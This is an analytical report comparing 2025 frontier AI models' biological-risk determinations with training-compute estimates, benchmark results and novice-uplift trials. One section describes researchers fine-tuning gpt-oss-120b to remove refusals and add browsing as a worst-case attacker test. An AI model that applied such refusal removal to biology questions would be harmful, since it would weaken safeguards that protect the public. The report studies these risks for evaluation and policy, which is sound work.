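| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
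| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

Across the five tests, gpt-5-thinking averaged 0.3 points lower than o3. The helpful-only versions also had similar scores. On one design task, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.975 and o3 scored 1.000, and on a harder version they scored 0.579 and 0.493. They scored 0.15 and 0.22 on a laboratory automation task, and 0.825 and 0.830 on a long virology design task. SecureBio's testers, who also questioned the models by hand, found the two broadly similar.

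These results make it hard to read the determinations as a ranking of how dangerous the models were. OpenAI judged o3 to be below the High threshold in April, then treated an almost equally capable model as High in August. By then it had already built safeguards for ChatGPT agent, and extending them to GPT-5 took less work than building new ones. The August determination shows that OpenAI expected to need the protections soon, but it provides very little evidence about whether gpt-5-thinking was more dangerous than o3.

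OpenAI applied the High safeguards to gpt-5-thinking whether or not it was using a mode that runs extra compute in parallel for a single answer. It also ran its biological tests in that mode, reasoning that parallel compute can raise some scores and that the model was already near the threshold. Two users of the same trained model could therefore get different levels of help, even though its training compute was the same.

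### Bounds for o3 and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI has published no training compute for either o3 or ChatGPT agent, and benchmark scores cannot supply it for reasoning models. The ranges in Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending, which put a ceiling on o1's compute, also allow rough bounds for o3. If o3 too started from GPT-4o (1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP) and reasoning training added 1% to 30%, the sums are:

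- lower bound: 1 × 10^25 × 1.01 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP
- upper bound: 5 × 10^25 × 1.30 = 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI chose the 1–30% range to cover the o3 preview that OpenAI announced in December 2024, and the version released in April may have had more training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training was growing about tenfold every four months. If o3's grew at that rate between the preview and the release, it could have reached 300% of the base model's compute, and the upper bound would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI apparently thinks the total was much lower. In September 2025 it named o3 among the models trained with less than about three times GPT-4's compute, which would be roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

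The agent's compute is more uncertain, because OpenAI disclosed only that the agent belongs to o3's family. Epoch AI's spending analysis allowed 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute for other models derived from GPT-4o, including one for operating a computer. If OpenAI made the agent by training o3 further, and the extra training fell within that range, the upper bound becomes 5 × 10^25 × (1 + 0.3 + 1) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the lower bound stays at about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

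These are outer limits, because each upper bound assumes that every uncertain quantity was near the top of its range. On the same assumptions, the ratio between the two models falls in a narrower range, with the agent taking 1 to 2 times as much training compute as o3. Even a large error in GPT-4o's figure would therefore leave them close together. The agent did better mainly where it could search and use tools, which adds inference compute, so a count of training operations would largely not reflect that difference.

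### GPT-5's compute

Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it thinks the true figure is probably under 10^26. Epoch AI allows for reinforcement learning having used between 10% and 200% as much compute as pre-training, a much larger share than in OpenAI's early reasoning models.

Converting those percentages to FLOP requires the size of the pre-training run, which OpenAI has not disclosed. A run the size of GPT-4o's is a reasonable assumption for a worked example. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

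| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training | Pre-training (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 32% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| 200% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

On this assumption, Epoch AI's median estimate implies that reinforcement learning used about a third as much compute as pre-training. The total passes 10^26 FLOP only if reinforcement learning used more than 1.63 times as much compute as pre-training.

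The starting figure is weak because Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores. The wider range for pre-training, 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, gives GPT-5 a total of between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That whole range is below the central hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5, about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5. By the central estimates, GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High and had rated GPT-4.5 Medium.

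The comparison covers only final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

### Why less training compute was enough

Every earlier numbered generation of GPT had taken roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. OpenAI could depart from this pattern because it had found that reasoning training could improve its models with less compute. According to OpenAI, this training teaches its models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

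Post-training was cheap to scale up at first because developers had spent so little on it. In an illustration from Epoch AI, pre-training costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million. Tripling the post-training would add $4 million, or about 2% of the total, while tripling the pre-training would add $400 million. Epoch AI thinks the new techniques made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training.

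It estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In the illustration, the total cost falls about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million ($20 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training). By this estimate, the GPT-4o-sized run in the example above, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would match an ordinary model pre-trained on about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP if reasoning training were added. That is above the central figure for GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 should do better than GPT-4.5 on tasks of this kind. This prediction is uncertain because GPT-4.5's compute could have been as high as 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

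Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. It may vary a lot in biology. Deep research, which had reasoning training, clearly beat GPT-4.5 on the faulty protocols but not on multiple-choice virology. Web search can also supply some of the facts that a model with less pre-training lacks, as it did for ChatGPT agent.

Longer reasoning takes more inference compute, which offsets some of the reduction in training compute. The tenfold figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI matched GPT-4.5's performance with a tenth of the total compute.

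OpenAI might have got an even stronger model by giving GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the problems to train the model on to do this well. Rivals were competing hard, particularly on coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Reinforcement learning is also slower on a larger model, because the model has to generate many long attempts to learn from.

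In a separate analysis of research spending, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning. A FLOP total therefore understates what a developer pays for a model with a lot of reasoning training.

Other companies also held back from larger pre-training runs in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, for a time, reasoning had brought comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. It quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, who thought pre-training was only "waiting for reasoning to catch up".

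Epoch AI also expected the advantage to be temporary. Once post-training takes as much compute as pre-training, tripling post-training compute doubles the total, and when post-training's share is higher, tripling it comes close to tripling the total. Epoch AI thought reasoning training could keep growing at its 2025 pace for little more than a year before developers had to increase total training compute again.

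## August 2025: Google, xAI and OpenAI's open-weight model

Three more models from the summer of 2025 make it harder to link training compute to the companies' risk determinations. On 1 August, Google placed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at its alert threshold, although the model may have taken little more training than a model Google had cleared. xAI's Grok 4 probably used more training compute than any other known model of the year, but xAI never decided whether it had crossed a biological threshold. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August, judged it below High, and disclosed enough for outsiders to calculate its training compute.

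### The alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several possible solutions to a problem at once. Google DeepMind ran its full set of safety tests because the model differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) places Deep Think at the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1 but does not determine whether it had reached that critical capability level.

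The decision rested mainly on expert opinion. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through the steps an attacker with few resources would need to take, then estimated how much the model would raise the chance of a successful attack and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind names this exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert. Unlike Anthropic, it reported no trial with novices.

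Other tests gave weaker support. Deep Think beat Google's earlier models on every multiple-choice benchmark that the company published. It often answered open questions in more detail than those models had, and some answers were potentially usable in practice. But it did not consistently help with all the steps that Google DeepMind considered bottlenecks. Outside testers, who had only interim results, found some gain in ability, but also errors that only an expert would notice and that a low-resourced attacker might not be able to correct.

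Google released the model with extra safeguards. The company blocked dangerous answers, limited each person's use, and had human reviewers examine use that an automated system flagged as suspicious. The model's protection against theft already met the standard for CBRN uplift 1, so the alert required no new security work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about the safeguards, so outsiders could not judge how well they worked.

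### More thinking or more training

In parallel thinking, a model follows several lines of reasoning at the same time, then compares or combines them into one answer. Ten lines take roughly ten times the inference compute of one line of the same length, but the training compute stays the same. If each line independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%. The model still has to identify the successful line, which is easier in mathematics, where it can check each step, than in biology, where checking may require a laboratory experiment.

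OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows what inference compute can do without any retraining, because users can set the same model to reason briefly or at length. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports these scores without tools:

| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
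| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |

On most tasks, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of reasoning length, so each further gain required a larger increase in inference compute. Accuracy rose most in mathematics and least on MMLU, which depends more on recall, although MMLU scores also had less room to rise.

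Extra inference compute did not help on a test closer to biological weapons. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) had several copies of gpt-oss-120b answer multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting and took the most popular answer, but adding copies did not raise the score. Voting removes scattered mistakes, but a model that learned a wrong fact will tend to repeat it in every attempt. With two options and nine independent voters, the majority is right about 73% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 27% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

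Google changed both inference and training for Deep Think. Google DeepMind trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques on material for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer reasoning alone raised gpt-oss-120b's score on the same exam by almost ten points, so inference compute could plausibly explain much of the difference.

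Results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad suggest that extra attempts don't fully explain Deep Think's advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% with the best of 32 attempts, while Deep Think scored 60.7% with one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, however, because a single Deep Think attempt already includes parallel reasoning.

The extra training may have mattered less in biology, since the additional material Google DeepMind describes was for mathematics and general reasoning. Inference compute would then account for more of the gain in biology, though better reasoning can carry over between subjects. Google DeepMind could have separated the two effects by testing Deep Think with parallel thinking switched off, but it published no such test.

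Google disclosed that it trained Deep Think on its own TPU chips, but not how many it used or for how long. Epoch AI has no compute figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro either, but judges that training it probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. If Google made Deep Think by training Gemini 2.5 Pro further, the same lower bound applies to Deep Think. There is no comparable basis for an upper bound.

The ratio between the two models' training compute is easier to bound. For models that OpenAI derived from GPT-4o, Epoch AI allowed for further training that used 1% to 100% of the original compute. As a rough guide, if the same range holds for Google, Deep Think took between 1.01 and 2 times the compute of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that the difference in compute between a cleared model and one at the alert threshold could be smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates for closed models.

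### The November verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

In its November report, Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had not reached CBRN uplift 1 but did not describe its analysis. It also found that its newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached even the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, and showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts found its answers generally accurate but saw little that was not already on the web and too little detail for an attacker to act on. Its main benefit was saving time. Outside testers thought the model might save time for people with technical training, but would give others minimal help and sometimes hinder them.

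In September, between the two verdicts, Google DeepMind revised its framework to shift the emphasis from what a model can do in isolation to how much additional harm it would likely cause in the real world. Under the new framework, a more capable model can receive a milder verdict if attackers would gain little from its answers. Google DeepMind called the framework better calibrated to real harm but kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

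The Deep Think alert is therefore poor evidence that the danger began with that model. It's also unclear whether Google DeepMind cleared Deep Think under the old or the new definition of the threshold.

### Grok 4 and xAI's limit on answers

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had done so without a safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, contains biological test results for versions with the safeguards removed. xAI used only the questions that did not require images.

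| Test | Grok 4 for developers | Grok 4 for consumers | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| WMDP biology | 87% | 88% | Not given |

These scores are high even compared with those of models OpenAI treated as High. SecureBio measured 46.0% for gpt-5-thinking on the text-only virology questions. The size of Grok 4's lead is uncertain because xAI does not state which answer format it used, and an easier format would inflate its scores. The results give no reason to think Grok 4 was weaker in biology than GPT-5.

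xAI called biology the area of highest concern for Grok 4. It also wrote, citing outside research, that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" to making biological weapons. That is close to OpenAI's description of High. But xAI concluded that Grok 4 posed a low risk overall once its safeguards were in place, and it made no finding about whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

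xAI had no such level in its rules. In its risk management framework, xAI (2025) sets a limit on how often a model may answer dangerous requests: fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in an internal set on biology and chemistry, which it developed with SecureBio. Under this rule, a weak model that answers everything fails, while a highly capable model that nearly always refuses passes. Passing shows that the safeguards work on those queries, but not how dangerous the model would be without them.

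xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), an earlier version of the framework released in February, proposed limits on benchmark scores, with 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 65% on WMDP biology as examples. Grok 4 without safeguards scored far above both, though xAI may have intended the limits for models with safeguards in place. In the August framework, xAI dropped these examples and promised further thresholds later.

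xAI's safeguards include filters that block detailed help with five parts of making a weapon: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, the underlying theory and laboratory methods. This approach has one advantage over the other companies' rules, since xAI can protect a model without first settling whether it is dangerous.

It is harder to tell whether Grok 4 met the limit. xAI reports that the model answered no more than 1% of harmful queries, even when testers tried to trick it, but those queries covered serious crime in general. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that xAI did not state whether it had met the limit on restricted queries or make clear whether the limit covers attempts to trick the model. The commentary on load-bearing safeguards calls xAI's claims about its safeguards dubious, partly because xAI did not explain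 how its filters work or how well they perform.

### Grok 4's training compute

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch AI based this estimate on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had increased the training. In July 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

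The chip-hours provide a partial check on the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 246 million hours would give 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At the usual utilisation of 30–50%, the total would be 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would require 57% utilisation, or some training in the faster 8-bit format. The estimate is therefore plausible but towards the high end.

Reinforcement learning adds another uncertainty. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it had used ten times as much compute for this stage of Grok 4 as for Grok 3. How much that adds depends on how large the stage was to begin with. Suppose xAI left the rest of the training unchanged, and reinforcement learning made up a share r of Grok 3's compute. Grok 4's total would then be 1 + 9r times Grok 3's, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP:

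- If r was 1%, the total is 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP.
- If r was 10%, the total is 8.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The second total would require the chips to run at almost 100% of their 16-bit peak for all 246 million hours, so the first is more consistent with Epoch AI's other figure. Epoch AI based both figures largely on the same vague public statements from xAI, so this consistency does not independently confirm the first total.

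Even if Grok 4 took only 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, that would be about five times the median estimate for GPT-5. It also scored high in biology, but without a determination it can't be grouped with either the cleared models or those that companies treated as possibly dangerous. Its published scores still make it more informative than Grok 3.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, so anyone can download the model and train it further. OpenAI can't withdraw it or add safeguards to copies that people already have. A test of the released version would therefore not measure what the model could do after a determined attacker trained it further.

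To estimate the worst case, Wallace and colleagues trained a near-final version of the model not to refuse, then trained it further to use a web browser and answer biological questions. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3:

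| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with o3 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a threat | Lower | About 20% (experts), below the model |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | 80% (consensus), above the model |
| Faulty protocols, open answers | Lower | 42% (median expert), above the model |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert), above the model |
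| Four SecureBio tests | Similar on average | – |

Most of the gain from the extra training came from removing refusals and using the browser. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data, but the filtering seems to have made little difference. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biological material.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High. OpenAI also found that other open models already scored close to that model on most of the tests, so the release would add little to what attackers could obtain.

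The model's weakness at correcting faulty protocols was important to the verdict that it fell below High. Outside reviewers suggested removing the older protocol test from the criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a required part of the assessment, arguing that it gave a unique safety signal. By August it was one of the few tests on which models still fell short of experts, so removing it would have weakened the case for that verdict.

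The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance. OpenAI's argument from small gains would arguably have put o3 above the High threshold, and two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b, the company treated gpt-5-thinking, which was about as capable as o3, as High. Unlike gpt-5-thinking, gpt-oss-120b cannot read images, and SecureBio found its fine-tuned version less reliable and less thorough than o3. But a High verdict also had different consequences for each model. OpenAI could release GPT-5 as High behind safeguards it controlled, whereas a High verdict on gpt-oss-120b would probably have prevented its release.

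Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach the High threshold even if each one adds little.

### The training compute of gpt-oss-120b

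OpenAI disclosed that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. That is 7.56 × 10^9 chip-seconds, and the conversion needs only the chip's peak speed and its utilisation:

| Number format | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

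The whole range is below 10^25 FLOP. To reach that level, OpenAI would have had to train entirely in 8-bit numbers at 67% utilisation, which is well above the usual rate.

The model's size gives a less precise check, because OpenAI disclosed the parameter count but described the training data only as "trillions of tokens". gpt-oss-120b is a mixture of experts with 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. By the rule of six, 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP would correspond to about 97 trillion tokens, six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI may have trained on that many, perhaps by repeating some of the data. If it used far fewer, the chips ran well below 30% of their peak, and the true compute was lower than the table shows. This possibility makes the lower end of the estimate less certain than the upper end.

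OpenAI lists the chip-hours under pre-training, so the figure may exclude the later reinforcement learning. If that stage added 30%, the top of the range would rise to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The worst-case version also had additional training, but OpenAI did not disclose how much. At $2 per chip-hour, the original run would have cost about $4.2 million, so the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined could have afforded substantial further training.

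Even with these gaps, the estimate for gpt-oss-120b is much firmer than those for closed models, because OpenAI published the chip type and the hours, and no part of the calculation depends on test scores. Epoch AI had to estimate the chip-hours for Grok 4 and had no hardware figures for Claude Opus 4. There is no estimate for Deep Think.

Under the 40% estimate for 16-bit numbers, gpt-oss-120b used about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute and a seventeenth of the median estimate for GPT-5. Yet after further training, it came close to o3 on several biological tests. OpenAI has not disclosed whether larger models generated any of gpt-oss-120b's original training data. If they did, the compute used to generate that data would not be included in gpt-oss-120b's total.

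## Tests of whether the 2025 models help novices

The decisions of summer 2025 can help locate a danger level only if the models that companies treated as possibly dangerous helped novices more than the models they had cleared. The companies' own tests leave this in doubt, so trials by outside researchers are important. In those trials, novices who used mid-2025 models did far better on computer-based biology tasks than novices who had only the internet. In the largest laboratory trial, however, novices who used the models completed the work no more often than those who had only the internet.

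### Epoch AI's critique

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg examined what eight AI developers had published about their biological tests. Anthropic had described ten tests of Opus 4. OpenAI had described four tests of o3 and o4-mini in less detail, and Google DeepMind and Meta had been even less thorough. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on the subject, and neither had xAI at that time.

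Developers rarely ran each other's tests. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knows how novices would have done with it in Anthropic's attack-planning trial. When one company clears a model and another declines to clear a similar one, the decisions may differ partly because one company tested more thoroughly.

Ho and Berg also doubted that the common question sets measured what an attacker would need. In one part of LAB-Bench, for example, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct versions.

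The companies' private tests might be more realistic, but outsiders can't check them. Ho and Berg accept that companies must keep some details secret, but doubt that this explains every omission, since an attacker would gain nothing from knowing the highest possible score on a planning trial. They also note that companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find, and suggest that outside testers may deserve more trust.

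They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But the tests could not rule this out, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. Their reasoning supports Anthropic's caution but not where it drew the line, because the same reasoning would make it hard to rule out the same risk from o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

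### The dispute over tacit knowledge

If making a biological weapon depends mainly on tacit knowledge (skill learned through practice), a model that only gives advice may be of little use to a novice, however well it scores on written tests.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* uses the history of weapons programmes to make the sceptical case. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia, but took five years to produce it. Scientists from the original institute had to work beside the staff there, who then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. She argues that teams and organisations hold knowledge that no single member has. She adds that a novice can't recognise a critical error in a model's instructions, and that even perfect instructions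 don't confer laboratory skill.

The Soviet case is only a partial guide to the thresholds. The plant was trying to manufacture a weapon for a state, whereas OpenAI's threshold concerns novices creating known threats on any scale. Unlike a written protocol, a model can also answer follow-up questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that troubleshooting advice is still written knowledge, and that the user has to know enough to judge it.

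In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, and identify elements of success in technical projects that a model can describe in words. They also questioned Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a laboratory procedure relevant to dangerous viruses, and judged the models' guidance accurate.

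All three models date from 2024, and the best available estimates of their training compute are just under 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. If Brent and McKelvey are right that such models could already guide a motivated user, the 2025 determinations were about a year late. But Brent and McKelvey judged the quality of the advice, and no novice tried to follow it in a laboratory. They also chose their example of the bomber because he succeeded, so it does not show how many others tried and failed.

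Anthropic had a little direct evidence from a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, some of whom could use a version of Claude. It saw no sign that the model helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. It acknowledged that the tasks were fairly basic. The result also complicates the case against the models, because a model can add little if novices already do well with a search engine.

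Ho and Berg took a middle position. They pointed out that expert virologists don't consider hands-on skill far more important than other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge consists of unwritten tips that a model could pass on. They gave similar weight to the objection that an attacker would need an expensive laboratory that is hard to acquire unnoticed, but noted that quite a lot of people already have access to one. They thought only physical trials were likely to answer the sceptics.

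### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it between 26 June and 22 August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological science fields, so they resembled the people with basic training covered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders. Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Forum.

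The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The second group could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, all without the classifiers that block dangerous content. That group also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI models.

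Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence modelling the construction of a virus, with a harmless virus as the product. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI models managed it and five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

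| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and participants with models also completed that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the cell culture difference was significant, at 80% with models and 63% without.

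On the main measure, the success rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. To get a more precise figure, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI models would raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of any positive effect was about 86%.

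The AI group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and that group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of molecular cloning. The models most likely gave modest help that seldom enabled a novice to finish, though the data are also consistent with no effect on completion.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast for success on the core tasks was 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and had overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory even without AI.

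### What a small trial can detect

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if one exists. Anthropic's eight-person pilot had so little power that it could support few firm conclusions, and even a trial with 153 people was small enough to leave a wide interval around its estimate.

If 20% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone and 40% succeed with a model, a trial with nine people in each group has only an 11% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This chance, called the trial's power, assumes the use of Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues also used. The test calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, and by convention a result is significant if that figure is below 5%. For example, if two of the nine people succeed without the model, at least seven of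 the nine must succeed with it for the result to be significant. When the true success rate is 40%, that happens only 2.5% of the time. The 11% is the average of these probabilities across every possible result in the control group, weighted by how likely each result is.

| | 9 people per group | 76 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40% | 11% | About 80% |
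| Success rate with the model needed for an 80% chance of detection, if 20% succeed without it | About 85% | About 40% |
| Gap in average scores needed for an 80% chance of detection | 16 points | 5 points |

The last row applies when graders score each person's work instead of recording success or failure. It assumes that individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, roughly the spread in Anthropic's planning trial. Scores carry more information than a pass or a fail, so groups of 8 to 10 were enough to show that Claude Opus 4 improved written plans, though too small to measure the improvement precisely.

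*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that shows the problem with pass-or-fail results. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure, five with OpenAI's o1 and five with only the internet. Three of the o1 group completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the internet group. Luck alone would produce an advantage at least this large about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small to give statistically significant results, and argue that such studies should mainly observe how people use the models.

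Although Hong and colleagues' trial was large, it had less power than planned because few participants succeeded. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, which would have given the trial 90% power. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a doubling of the odds.

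### Trials on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten novices without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most did a single long task under one of the two conditions.

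| Test | Internet only | With AI models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| One coding task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not given |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not given |

Zhang and colleagues report 4.16 times greater accuracy overall, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which looks larger than the change in the success rate when success is not rare. In their adjusted results, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. That is still a large effect, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, the value for no effect.

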